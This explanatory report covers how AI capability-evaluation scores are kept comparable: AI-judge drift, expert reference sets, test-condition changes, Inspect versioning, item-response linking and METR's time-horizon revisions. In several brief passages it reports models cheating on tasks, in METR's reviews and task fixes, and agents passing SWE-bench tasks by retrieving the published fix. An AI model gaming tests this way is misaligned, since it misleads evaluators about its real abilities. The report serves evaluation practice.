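Some of this turnover would have happened without a new version, because a judge can rank the same proposals differently when it grades them twice. The new version accounted for 35 of the 39 percentage points of turnover for Gemma, but only 12 of the 37 for Qwen.

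The Mistral result would be easy to miss because only the final score had stopped being informative. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped to separate good proposals from bad ones. The same model could still tell good computer code from bad, so a judge that passes a check in one field may fail in another. A developer that uses one judge for both cyber and biology tests would need to check it separately on each.

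### AI judges in biology

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested AI judges on work closer to dangerous-capability evaluation. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques. An automatic grader scored the answers against rubrics. It did as well as human experts in preliminary checks, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

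A follow-up by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, shows how narrow the evidence was. The test set has 48 answers, each graded by three biologists with doctorates. All 48 come from Mistral-7B, a small model far weaker than the ones developers now need to test. A grader that can spot a weak model's mistakes may miss a subtle error in a fluent protocol from a frontier model. It may also fail a correct answer that takes an approach the rubric does not cover.

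Dev and colleagues had several AI judges score these answers and measured the average gap between each judge's score and the experts' average, as a share of the full scale. With the same rubric, the gap was 12.0% for GPT-4.1 and 26.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three people without advanced biology training had an average gap of 18.7%. GPT-4.1's advantage over these non-experts was not statistically significant in the most conservative analysis.

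The format of the instructions also mattered. When the judges considered one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric, Haiku's error fell to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the instructions to reduce one judge's error could therefore increase the error of its replacement.

An average error also doesn't show whether a grader scored too high or too low, so it can't show whether the scores exaggerate or understate the danger. Jin and colleagues, who did report the direction, found that their AI judge ranked models in roughly the same order as the three experts but gave higher scores. On a 100-point scale, it overrated how well models resisted harmful requests by 23.8 points, which made them look safer, and how usable their harmful answers were by 18.4 points, which made them look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues used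 the judge only to rank models. A developer that compared the judge's scores with a threshold set by experts would be comparing numbers on two different scales.

### Building and using a reference set

The basic protection against drift is a reference set, a collection of answers that experts have already graded. At every release, the evaluator runs the current grader on these answers and compares its decisions with the experts'. The answers and the expert grades do not change, so any change in agreement beyond normal variation must come from the grader.

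*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this principle to distinguish a changed judge from a worse product in continuous monitoring. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li made the grading instructions stricter, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

Li also found that a common mistake, repeating a standard statistical test each time a new result arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. A team that checks its grader after every batch should use a method designed for repeated checks or fix the number of checks in advance.

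The set needs enough correct and wrong answers to measure both error rates. Suppose it has 100 wrong answers, and the old grader passes 5 while the new one passes those 5 and 10 more. If the graders were equally strict, all ten changes would go in the same direction only about once in 500 times. With 20 wrong answers, the same drift would produce about two changes, which could easily be luck. Numerical scores carry more information than passes and failures. Sunkavalli detected four of the five changes in severity with 20 essays, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

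Simple percentage agreement can make a poor grader look good. If 80 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a grader that fails everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that fails everything gets 0. In the earlier example, with 20 correct and 80 wrong answers, the drop in specificity from 95% to 85% lowers simple agreement from 95% to 87% and kappa from 0.85 to 0.66. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so evaluators should compare kappa values only when they come from the same set of answers. Kappa also does not show whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient, so evaluators need to count false passes and false failures separately.

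The reference set, like the test itself, has to stay private, because a judge that has seen the reference answers and their grades can look accurate without being able to grade new work. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already-decided papers that it reported recognising, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected.

### Replacing a judge

Before a new judge takes over, evaluators can run it alongside the old one on the same answers. They should run each judge twice to see how much its decisions vary when the version stays the same. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 gradings to check for problems, starting with the most serious. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, evaluators should not use it. If its ranking of the answers differs from the old judge's by more than normal variation, they should grade everything again or keep the old judge. If it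 is only harsher or more lenient overall, they can recalibrate the scores.

Zhang and Yang tested the check on a change of judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 reference proposals, the new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the two versions put 12.5% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. The check recommended recalibration. The small set had identified the kind of problem but understated its size, since on a larger set the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the versions disagreed on 33% of proposals. Recalibration reduced the disagreement to 19%.

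When a new judge disagrees with the old one, the old one may be wrong, so experts have to settle a sample of the disagreements, preferably without knowing which judge gave which verdict. Calibration against human grades can also help. In the worst case Sunkavalli reports, it reduced the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, though it could not remove the judge's disagreements with people about particular essays.

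The old and new judges can be compared side by side only while the old one is available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider ended access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts, so the English results have no scores from it. A developer can avoid this by using an open model that it runs itself, or by comparing the two judges as soon as the replacement is available. Otherwise, the expert-graded reference set is the only link between the old scores and the new ones.

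### Blind audits and fresh answers

A grader can do well on an old reference set but badly on the latest model's answers. To check for this, evaluators need experts to grade some of those answers. The experts should not know which model wrote an answer or how the grader scored it. If evaluators mix in some old reference answers, they can also tell whether the experts' standards have changed, for example after new people join.

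The audit should cover both passes and failures. People naturally look harder at suspicious successes, as METR does when it reviews possible cheating, but a rule-out depends on the failures being real. The results of a random audit also give a more direct correction than the earlier formula:

*p* = pass rate × share of passes that experts confirm + failure rate × share of failures that experts overturn.

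Suppose the grader passes 31 of 100 attempts. Experts confirm 19 of those and find one correct answer among the 69 failures, so the true success rate is 20%. This calculation does not need the grader's old error rates, which may not apply to the new model.

Experts will seldom have time to check every answer. If they check 30 randomly chosen answers that were graded as failures and find none that are correct, up to about 10% of all the graded failures could still be correct. In this example, that would be as many as seven attempts, enough to raise the success rate from 19% to 26%. A developer whose model is close to a threshold would need a larger audit.

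Evaluators can add the audited answers to the reference set so that it covers the newest models, while keeping the old answers to detect drift. They should report the grader's accuracy on old and new answers separately. If accuracy is steady on the old answers but falls on the new ones, the newer models are producing work the grader can't assess reliably, and going back to an earlier version of the grader would not help. The rubric may need to cover new approaches, or experts may have to take over some of the grading.

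Readers of a published evaluation need to know whether anyone made these checks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report how closely human graders agreed, which model did any automatic grading, and whether its grades were compared with those of people or other automatic graders. The comparison is most useful if the developer also reports which model wrote the answers, since the RAND results for Mistral-7B are weak evidence of how well the same judge would grade a frontier model.

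## What must stay fixed for two runs to count as the same test?

A score depends on the task files, the software and hardware the agent works with, and its time and text budgets, as well as on the grader. If any of these changes between releases along with the model, the difference between two scores no longer measures the model alone. In one experiment, changing only the computing resources available to an agent moved its score by 6 percentage points.

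### What determines a score besides the model

In a hypothetical task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a small web server and read a secret file. It has two hours, no internet access and five attempts. It succeeds twice, for a score of 40%. Each change below could alter that score even if the model stays the same.

| Condition | Example of a change | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
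| Task text and files | The instructions now name the faulty file | Rises, because the agent can skip the search |
| Software environment | A routine update repairs the flaw | Falls to zero, because no attack can work |
| Scaffold | The new software cuts off long error messages | Falls, because the agent misses a clue |
| Prompts | The agent must now test its attack before submitting | Rises, because it catches its own mistakes |
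| Tools and internet | Web search is available | Rises, because the agent finds a published attack |
| Token and time limits | One hour instead of two | Falls, because slow attempts run out of time |
| Number of attempts | One success in five now counts as a pass | Rises to 100% on this task |
| Grader | A stray space after the secret now counts as an error | Falls, because the grader rejects correct answers |
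| Analysis code | The calculation now leaves out one crashed attempt | Rises to 50%, or two successes in four |

Some of these edits would look like ordinary maintenance. An engineer who installs a security update doesn't mean to change the test, but the next model will fail the task however capable it is.

More attempts do not fix the problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what test scores can measure, describe a score roughly as

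observed score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Repeating a test averages out random error but not the other three effects, so a score can have a narrow margin of error and still be misleading.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when the model had to pick one correct option. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden this improvement, possibly because both models had reached its ceiling. Anyone who compared o1's 59% in the easier format with o3's 44% in the harder one would have wrongly concluded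 that the newer model was worse.

### How much the set-up can move a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the 6-point difference. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The test's developers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a strict maximum and shut down any task that exceeded it, even briefly.

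Anthropic then ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict maximum to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended resources, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold setting and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the extra resources began to help agents solve tasks.

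Resource limits can also favour one model over another. On a statistics task, some models began by installing large software libraries and ran out of memory before writing the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. On a dangerous-capability test, a tight limit could make a model that installs large libraries look incapable, even though an attacker could rent a larger computer.

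The effect depends on the test. On SWE-bench, whose coding tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. It recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of resources and capping its use at a higher level, with the two levels chosen so that scores at each differ by no more than chance. Until developers document and match their set-ups, it would distrust gaps of less than 3 points between models.

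Access to information can affect scores more than memory does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked agents from seeing the version history of the software they were repairing and restricted their internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The lower scores are better measures of repair skill, because agents had earned many of the lost passes by retrieving the published fix.

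Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are scored. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

A model's score can vary between runs even when the conditions are identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models in two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Evaluators also cannot compare an average success rate with a best-of-five result, because a model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

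The analysis can matter more than any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on which rule METR used to handle cheating. Leaving out the affected data gave an intermediate figure of 71 hours, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

### Version control in Inspect

Software developers manage this kind of change with version control, which gives each state of a set of files a permanent identifier and records every edit. Evaluators can do the same with a test, but they also need a rule for deciding which edits make old and new scores incomparable.

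Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. (A task can be a whole benchmark.) The collection's *Task Versioning* rules give each task a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when an edit, for example to the prompt, data or scoring, could make the same model's results before and after the edit incomparable. The letter advances when an edit, such as renaming an option, could break the commands people use to run the task. One edit can change both, and contributors must record every new version in a changelog.

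Two versions of MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, came out a week apart. Version 3-A, dated 19 February 2026, skipped a competition that was no longer available, and version 4-B raised a time limit to six minutes. If a developer had tested GPT-4o on 3-A and GPT-5 on 4-B, and GPT-5 had scored higher, the extra time could explain some or all of the difference.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either rerunning the older model on the new version of the test or running the new model on the old version. The first option benefits from any repairs to the test, but it requires a new run for every earlier model in the comparison and fails if a provider has withdrawn one. The second needs only one new run but keeps the old version's faults.

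A new version number means that scores might have changed, but it doesn't show by how much. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* includes an example in which GPT-4o wins medals in 18% of competitions on version 3-A and 32% on version 4-B, and links the higher score to version 4-B's longer time limit. But the standard errors are 8 and 10 points, so the 14-point difference could easily be due to chance.

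Even runs with the same version number may not be comparable. Under the same guide, results count as comparable if their logs show the same number. But according to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, users can change a task's prompts or grader model through its options, without editing the code, so two developers could both run version 4 with different grader models.

To find such differences, evaluators have to compare the logs themselves. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists what Inspect records for each run, including:

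- the task version, the options chosen and the identifiers of the individual questions
- the model, its settings and the scaffold
- the grader, the number of attempts and the limits on time, tokens and cost
- the exact version of the code and of the software packages it uses
- whether anyone had edited the code without saving the edit to the version history
- any settings that someone changed during the run.

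This covers most of the conditions in the table above. The main gap is hardware. Inspect records the type of test environment and its configuration file, but its run-level record has no dedicated field for the processor or how busy the system was, so evaluators would have to add these themselves.

Inspect also keeps the transcripts, so evaluators can correct a grading fault without rerunning the model. METR did this when it found that its scoring code rejected correct answers containing extra spaces or line breaks. When someone changes a score in Inspect, the log can keep the original value, the editor's name and the reason for the change, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Without that history, a later reader could mistake a corrected score for a change in the model.

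### A small check after each update

Version control records deliberate edits but can miss the side effects of an update to an operating system, cloud service or other outside software. Evaluators can look for these side effects by running a small, fixed check after each update and before testing a new model.

The easiest check is to regrade a set of archived answers. A scoring program should give exactly the same results as before. Evaluators can then confirm that each task's known solution still passes, and run a fixed selection of tasks on an unchanged model, ideally an open one that they host themselves.

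A small check will catch only large changes in the pass rate. If the reference model passes about half its attempts, comparing 100 attempts before the update with 100 after it has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 20 percentage points. Crashes are a more sensitive sign. Suppose an update raises the crash rate from 0.5% to 5.8%, the range that Anthropic saw. The chance of three or more crashes in 100 independent attempts would rise from about 1.4% to about 93%. The check should therefore count crashes separately from ordinary failures.

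### Frozen conditions and best performance

If test conditions never change, scores remain comparable but increasingly understate what an attacker with better software could do. A scaffold designed for last year's models may give a new model too little time, or lack tools that the model could use well.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, criticizes METR's time horizons. It argues that much of the practical progress around late 2025 came from improved scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's general-purpose scaffolds were almost certainly worse.

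METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, or GPT-5 ran in Codex, instead of in METR's own scaffold. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat it in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed the result.

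Claude Code and Codex may have lost their advantage because people normally use them interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR also thought small changes to the prompts might moderately improve both products.

The best scaffold can also differ between models. For Opus 4.5, METR used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it used Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Preliminary results suggested that each model did better in the scaffold METR had chosen for it, so using the same scaffold for both would have put one at a disadvantage.

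These results cover only two models on one set of tasks, and other evidence conflicts with them. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that better tools, scaffolds and prompts could each raise a model's score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model. A developer can't assume that an old scaffold is good enough for a new model without trying others.

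The solution is to test each new model twice. One run repeats the old conditions exactly to show the trend. The other informs the safety decision, and uses the best scaffold, prompts and tools the evaluators can find, with limits that match a serious attacker's resources. The invented scores below show why the two runs should stay separate. In this example, the developer adds safeguards once a model scores 50%.

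| | Old conditions | Best elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 30% | 42% |
| New model | 38% | 55% |

The new model's best score, 55%, shows that it needs extra safeguards, although its 8-point gain under the old conditions suggests that it doesn't. Comparing that 55% with the previous model's original 30% would suggest a gain of 25 points, but 12 of those come from improvements that also help the previous model.

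The previous model is worth rerunning in the better scaffold, where it scored 42%. If it had scored 52%, the better scaffold would have taken an already released model past the threshold, and the developer would need to reconsider its decision to release the model without safeguards. The table also shows that a trend measured under old conditions can understate progress. The new model leads by 8 points in the old scaffold but by 13 in the better one, because it benefits more from the improvements.

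Some new abilities may not show up under the old test conditions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prompt models consistently when comparing them. It also recommends separate assessments for new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, even if the model does worse on traditional tests.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Outsiders seldom see a developer's logs, so they depend on the published report to spot a changed test. The STREAM reporting standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test is meant to represent, its construction and grading, elicitation, results, comparisons with people or other models, and the developer's conclusions. Several ask for details that would reveal a change if two reports gave different answers:

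- how many questions the model attempted, how many the full test contains and how the developer chose any subset
- the answer format, and any departure from the method its designers recommend
- the grader model, any modifications to it and an example of its instructions
- the version of the model tested and the safeguards active at the time
- the prompts, scaffold and tools, the limits on time or tokens, and settings that control randomness
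- the number of runs and the margin of error
- results under other conditions, such as different tools or safeguards.

Developers can use the last item to report both the frozen run and the best-elicited one. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with a better scaffold, higher limits and the best of five answers.

STREAM's summary checklist does not include the test's version number or a list of changes since the developer last used it. If a developer rewrote ten questions and kept the total the same, its report could meet the standard without revealing the edit. Reporting the version number and changes would close much of this gap. For a private test, the developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. Outsiders could then confirm that two reports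 used the same files without seeing the questions.

Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that developers fell some way short of even the existing criteria. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation for any test. Quality also varied within a single report. OpenAI clearly described how it had changed one biology test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions, but did not explain how the easier virology format might have affected o3's score.

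## How can scores be compared when the task suite changes?

Developers cannot keep a task suite unchanged forever, because some tasks leak or turn out to be faulty, and models eventually saturate the rest. To compare scores from before and after a revision, evaluators need to link the two versions, which they can do by running some of the same models on both or keeping some of the same tasks in both. After METR revised its time-horizon suite in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed substantially, falling 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rising 55% for GPT-5.

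### Linking two versions through an old model

Suppose an old model scores 60% on version 1 of a test and 45% on version 2. The model is the same, so version 2 must be harder. A new model then scores 55% on version 2, and the developer wants to know what it would have scored on version 1.

Adding back the 15 points gives 70%, but the same rule would turn a score of 90% into 105%. Statisticians avoid this by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The old model's log-odds are ln(60/40) = 0.41 on version 1 and ln(45/55) = −0.20 on version 2, so version 2 is harder by 0.61. The new model's 55% on version 2 is a log-odds of 0.20. Adding 0.61 gives 0.81, which converts back to about 69%. By the same method, 90% on version 2 corresponds to 94% on version 1.

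Safety thresholds need converting too. If the developer had decided to add safeguards at 65% on version 1, the equivalent threshold on version 2 is 50%. A developer that kept the 65% threshold would see a score of 55%, conclude that the model was well below it, and leave off safeguards that the model needs.

The converted score is much less certain than the raw one. If each version has 100 tasks, each model attempts every task once, and only one old model is used, the 95% interval for the new model's equivalent score runs from 53% to 82%. Using five old models would narrow it to 58%–78%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the new model's 100 attempts. The old models should also have middling scores, because the standard error of the log-odds is about three and a half times as large for a model that solves 2 tasks in 100 as for one that solves half.

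### Item-response theory and anchor tasks

The calculation above treats all the tasks in a version as equally hard. Suppose instead that half of version 2 is easy and half is hard, and that the old model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so it still scores 45%. A new model that solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones still scores 55%, but its equivalent score on version 1 is now 77%. To avoid this error, evaluators need the results for each task and a method that estimates each task's difficulty separately.

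Item-response theory, which comes from educational testing, is such a method. A common version of its formula is

success probability = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and σ turns any number into a probability. The discrimination, *a*, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. A simpler version, the Rasch model, uses the same *a* for every task.

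A program finds the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes several advantages of this method over a plain percentage. A mislabelled question tends to have low discrimination, so it counts for less. Success on a hard task also affects the ability estimate differently from success on an easy one, which may keep strong models distinguishable for longer. However, the formula cannot separate two models that solve every task, because neither has failed a task that would show the limit of its ability.

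The scale has no natural zero. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Abilities from two suites analysed separately therefore can't be compared. Anchor tasks, which evaluators keep unchanged in both versions, make them comparable, even if no model takes both versions. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the analysis of version 1 and −0.4 in the analysis of version 2. If the units are otherwise the same, adding 0.6 to every ability and difficulty from version 2 puts all the results on one scale.

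### How a link breaks

Evaluators can link scores from the old and new suites by running old models on the new suite, but only while they can still run those models, and providers regularly withdraw models. They can also use anchors, which are tasks that appear in both suites, as long as those tasks keep the same difficulty.

Suppose the old model can no longer be run and the developer relies on 20 equally hard anchors, of which the new model can solve half. A software update then breaks four of them. The new model's success rate on the anchors falls from 50% to 40%, which lowers its log-odds by 0.41. In the earlier example, its equivalent score on version 1 would fall from 69% to 60%, and the new model would look no better than the old one. If four anchors had leaked instead and the new model solved them every time, its equivalent score would rise to 77%.

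*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) shows how to look for altered tasks, using translations of two benchmarks as the altered versions. The researchers chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these anchors to put the English and translated questions on one scale, then tested whether each remaining question had become easier or harder. Evaluators could run the same check after revising a suite, but it would detect only tasks that had changed relative to the anchors. If every anchor leaked at once, the check would miss it and the new models would look more capable.

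The formula also assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses a common exception, where some questions systematically favour particular models. Its method places models and questions in an abstract space and predicts that a model will do better on questions close to it. These exceptions can distort linking. If an old model is unusually good at chemistry and version 2 contains less of it, that model's score will drop, and version 2 will look harder than it is for other models.

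Using several linking models from different developers reduces this risk. Evaluators can also check that the anchors test the same skill as the tasks around them. *BenchMIRT*, a method from the Allen Institute for AI, could help because it analyzes a benchmark question by question to identify the capabilities being measured.

If linking models' scores imply different changes in difficulty, adjusting old scores may be unreliable. After Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Opus 5's score fell and Mythos 5's rose. In log-odds, Opus 5's change suggests that the test became harder by 0.16, and Mythos 5's suggests that it became easier by 0.12. These shifts are small and opposite, so there is no consistent change to correct for. The safest course is to compare a new model only with the updated scores.

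### METR's revised suite

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and usually reports it at a 50% success rate. In the notation METR now uses,

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula also gives the 80% time horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% time horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

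This resembles the item-response formula, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas in item-response theory it is inferred from the models' results. In principle, METR can therefore add tasks without anchors if it knows how long each one takes a person.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and left 102 unchanged. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

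METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that had been far from the frontier when they were released. It ran o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before their provider withdrew the models, but only with its old evaluation software.

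| Model | Time horizon, version 1 | Time horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

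Six of these seven new estimates fall within the old margins of error, and the seventh, for GPT-4 1106, falls just below its old margin. But comparisons between models changed a lot. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times GPT-4 1106's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one.

Comparing scores from different versions of the task suite can also reverse the ranking of two models. On version 1, Grok 4 had a time horizon of 109 minutes and o3 had one of 94 minutes. METR re-estimated o3's time horizon at 121 minutes on the new version but did not re-estimate Grok 4's, so comparing the latest figure for each model would put o3 ahead.

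Progress looked faster on the new suite because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, or 4.6-fold growth per year compared with 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one.

Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. This supports the old trend less than it seems to, because METR had to reuse the version 1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early part of the line was the same in both versions.

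METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It accepted this because the new suite gives more precise results for strong models. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central figure and is now 2.3 times.

The revision can even change the influence of tasks that METR did not edit. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. If a family grows from 4 tasks to 16, the weight of each original task falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

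### Separating the tasks from the software

METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect at the same time as it changed the tasks. To tell which change was responsible for a different result, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three models on the new tasks in both.

For example, o3's time horizon on the old tasks was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Changing the tasks raised the estimate in both systems, while switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it on the old tasks and slightly raised it on the new ones.

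METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o both had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria than in Inspect, and GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. METR suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or the prompts. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference between the two systems.

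### The March correction

A third change, in March 2026, was to the curve fitting rather than the tasks or the software. METR had been penalizing large values of β, a common way to prevent extreme estimates, but the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Comparing a February figure with an April one would therefore have understated the improvement. This kind of change is much easier to handle than a change of tasks, because METR could recalculate every model's time horizon from stored results.

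METR then examined other choices in the analysis and found that very easy tasks have a surprising influence on the time horizon. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute. When the model does fail one, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This can only improve the model's results, yet its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

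Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, although METR's standard method gives each model its own slope. The choice of curve matters most for models near the top of the suite, because there are few long tasks to determine the curve there.

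### The ceiling and the November tasks

By early 2026 the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and did not take the 12-hour figure literally. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

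METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. This description comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

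That is about 110 days, compared with the January estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. Progress may have sped up, but the difference is smaller than the 34-day change that the January revision produced by itself. To tell whether faster progress or the change in tasks explains the difference, readers would need results for the same models on both sets of tasks. They would also need to know how METR obtained the human times for the longest tasks, since it had estimated most of the times for long tasks in version 1.1.

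Scores on open-ended tasks are even harder to link. Newsroom America reports that METR researcher Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks without a clear check for success.

### Is human time a reliable scale?

METR's method works best if a given increase in the time a task takes humans always means a similar increase in its difficulty for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear.

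The relationship between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for AI models was close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. A rise in a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

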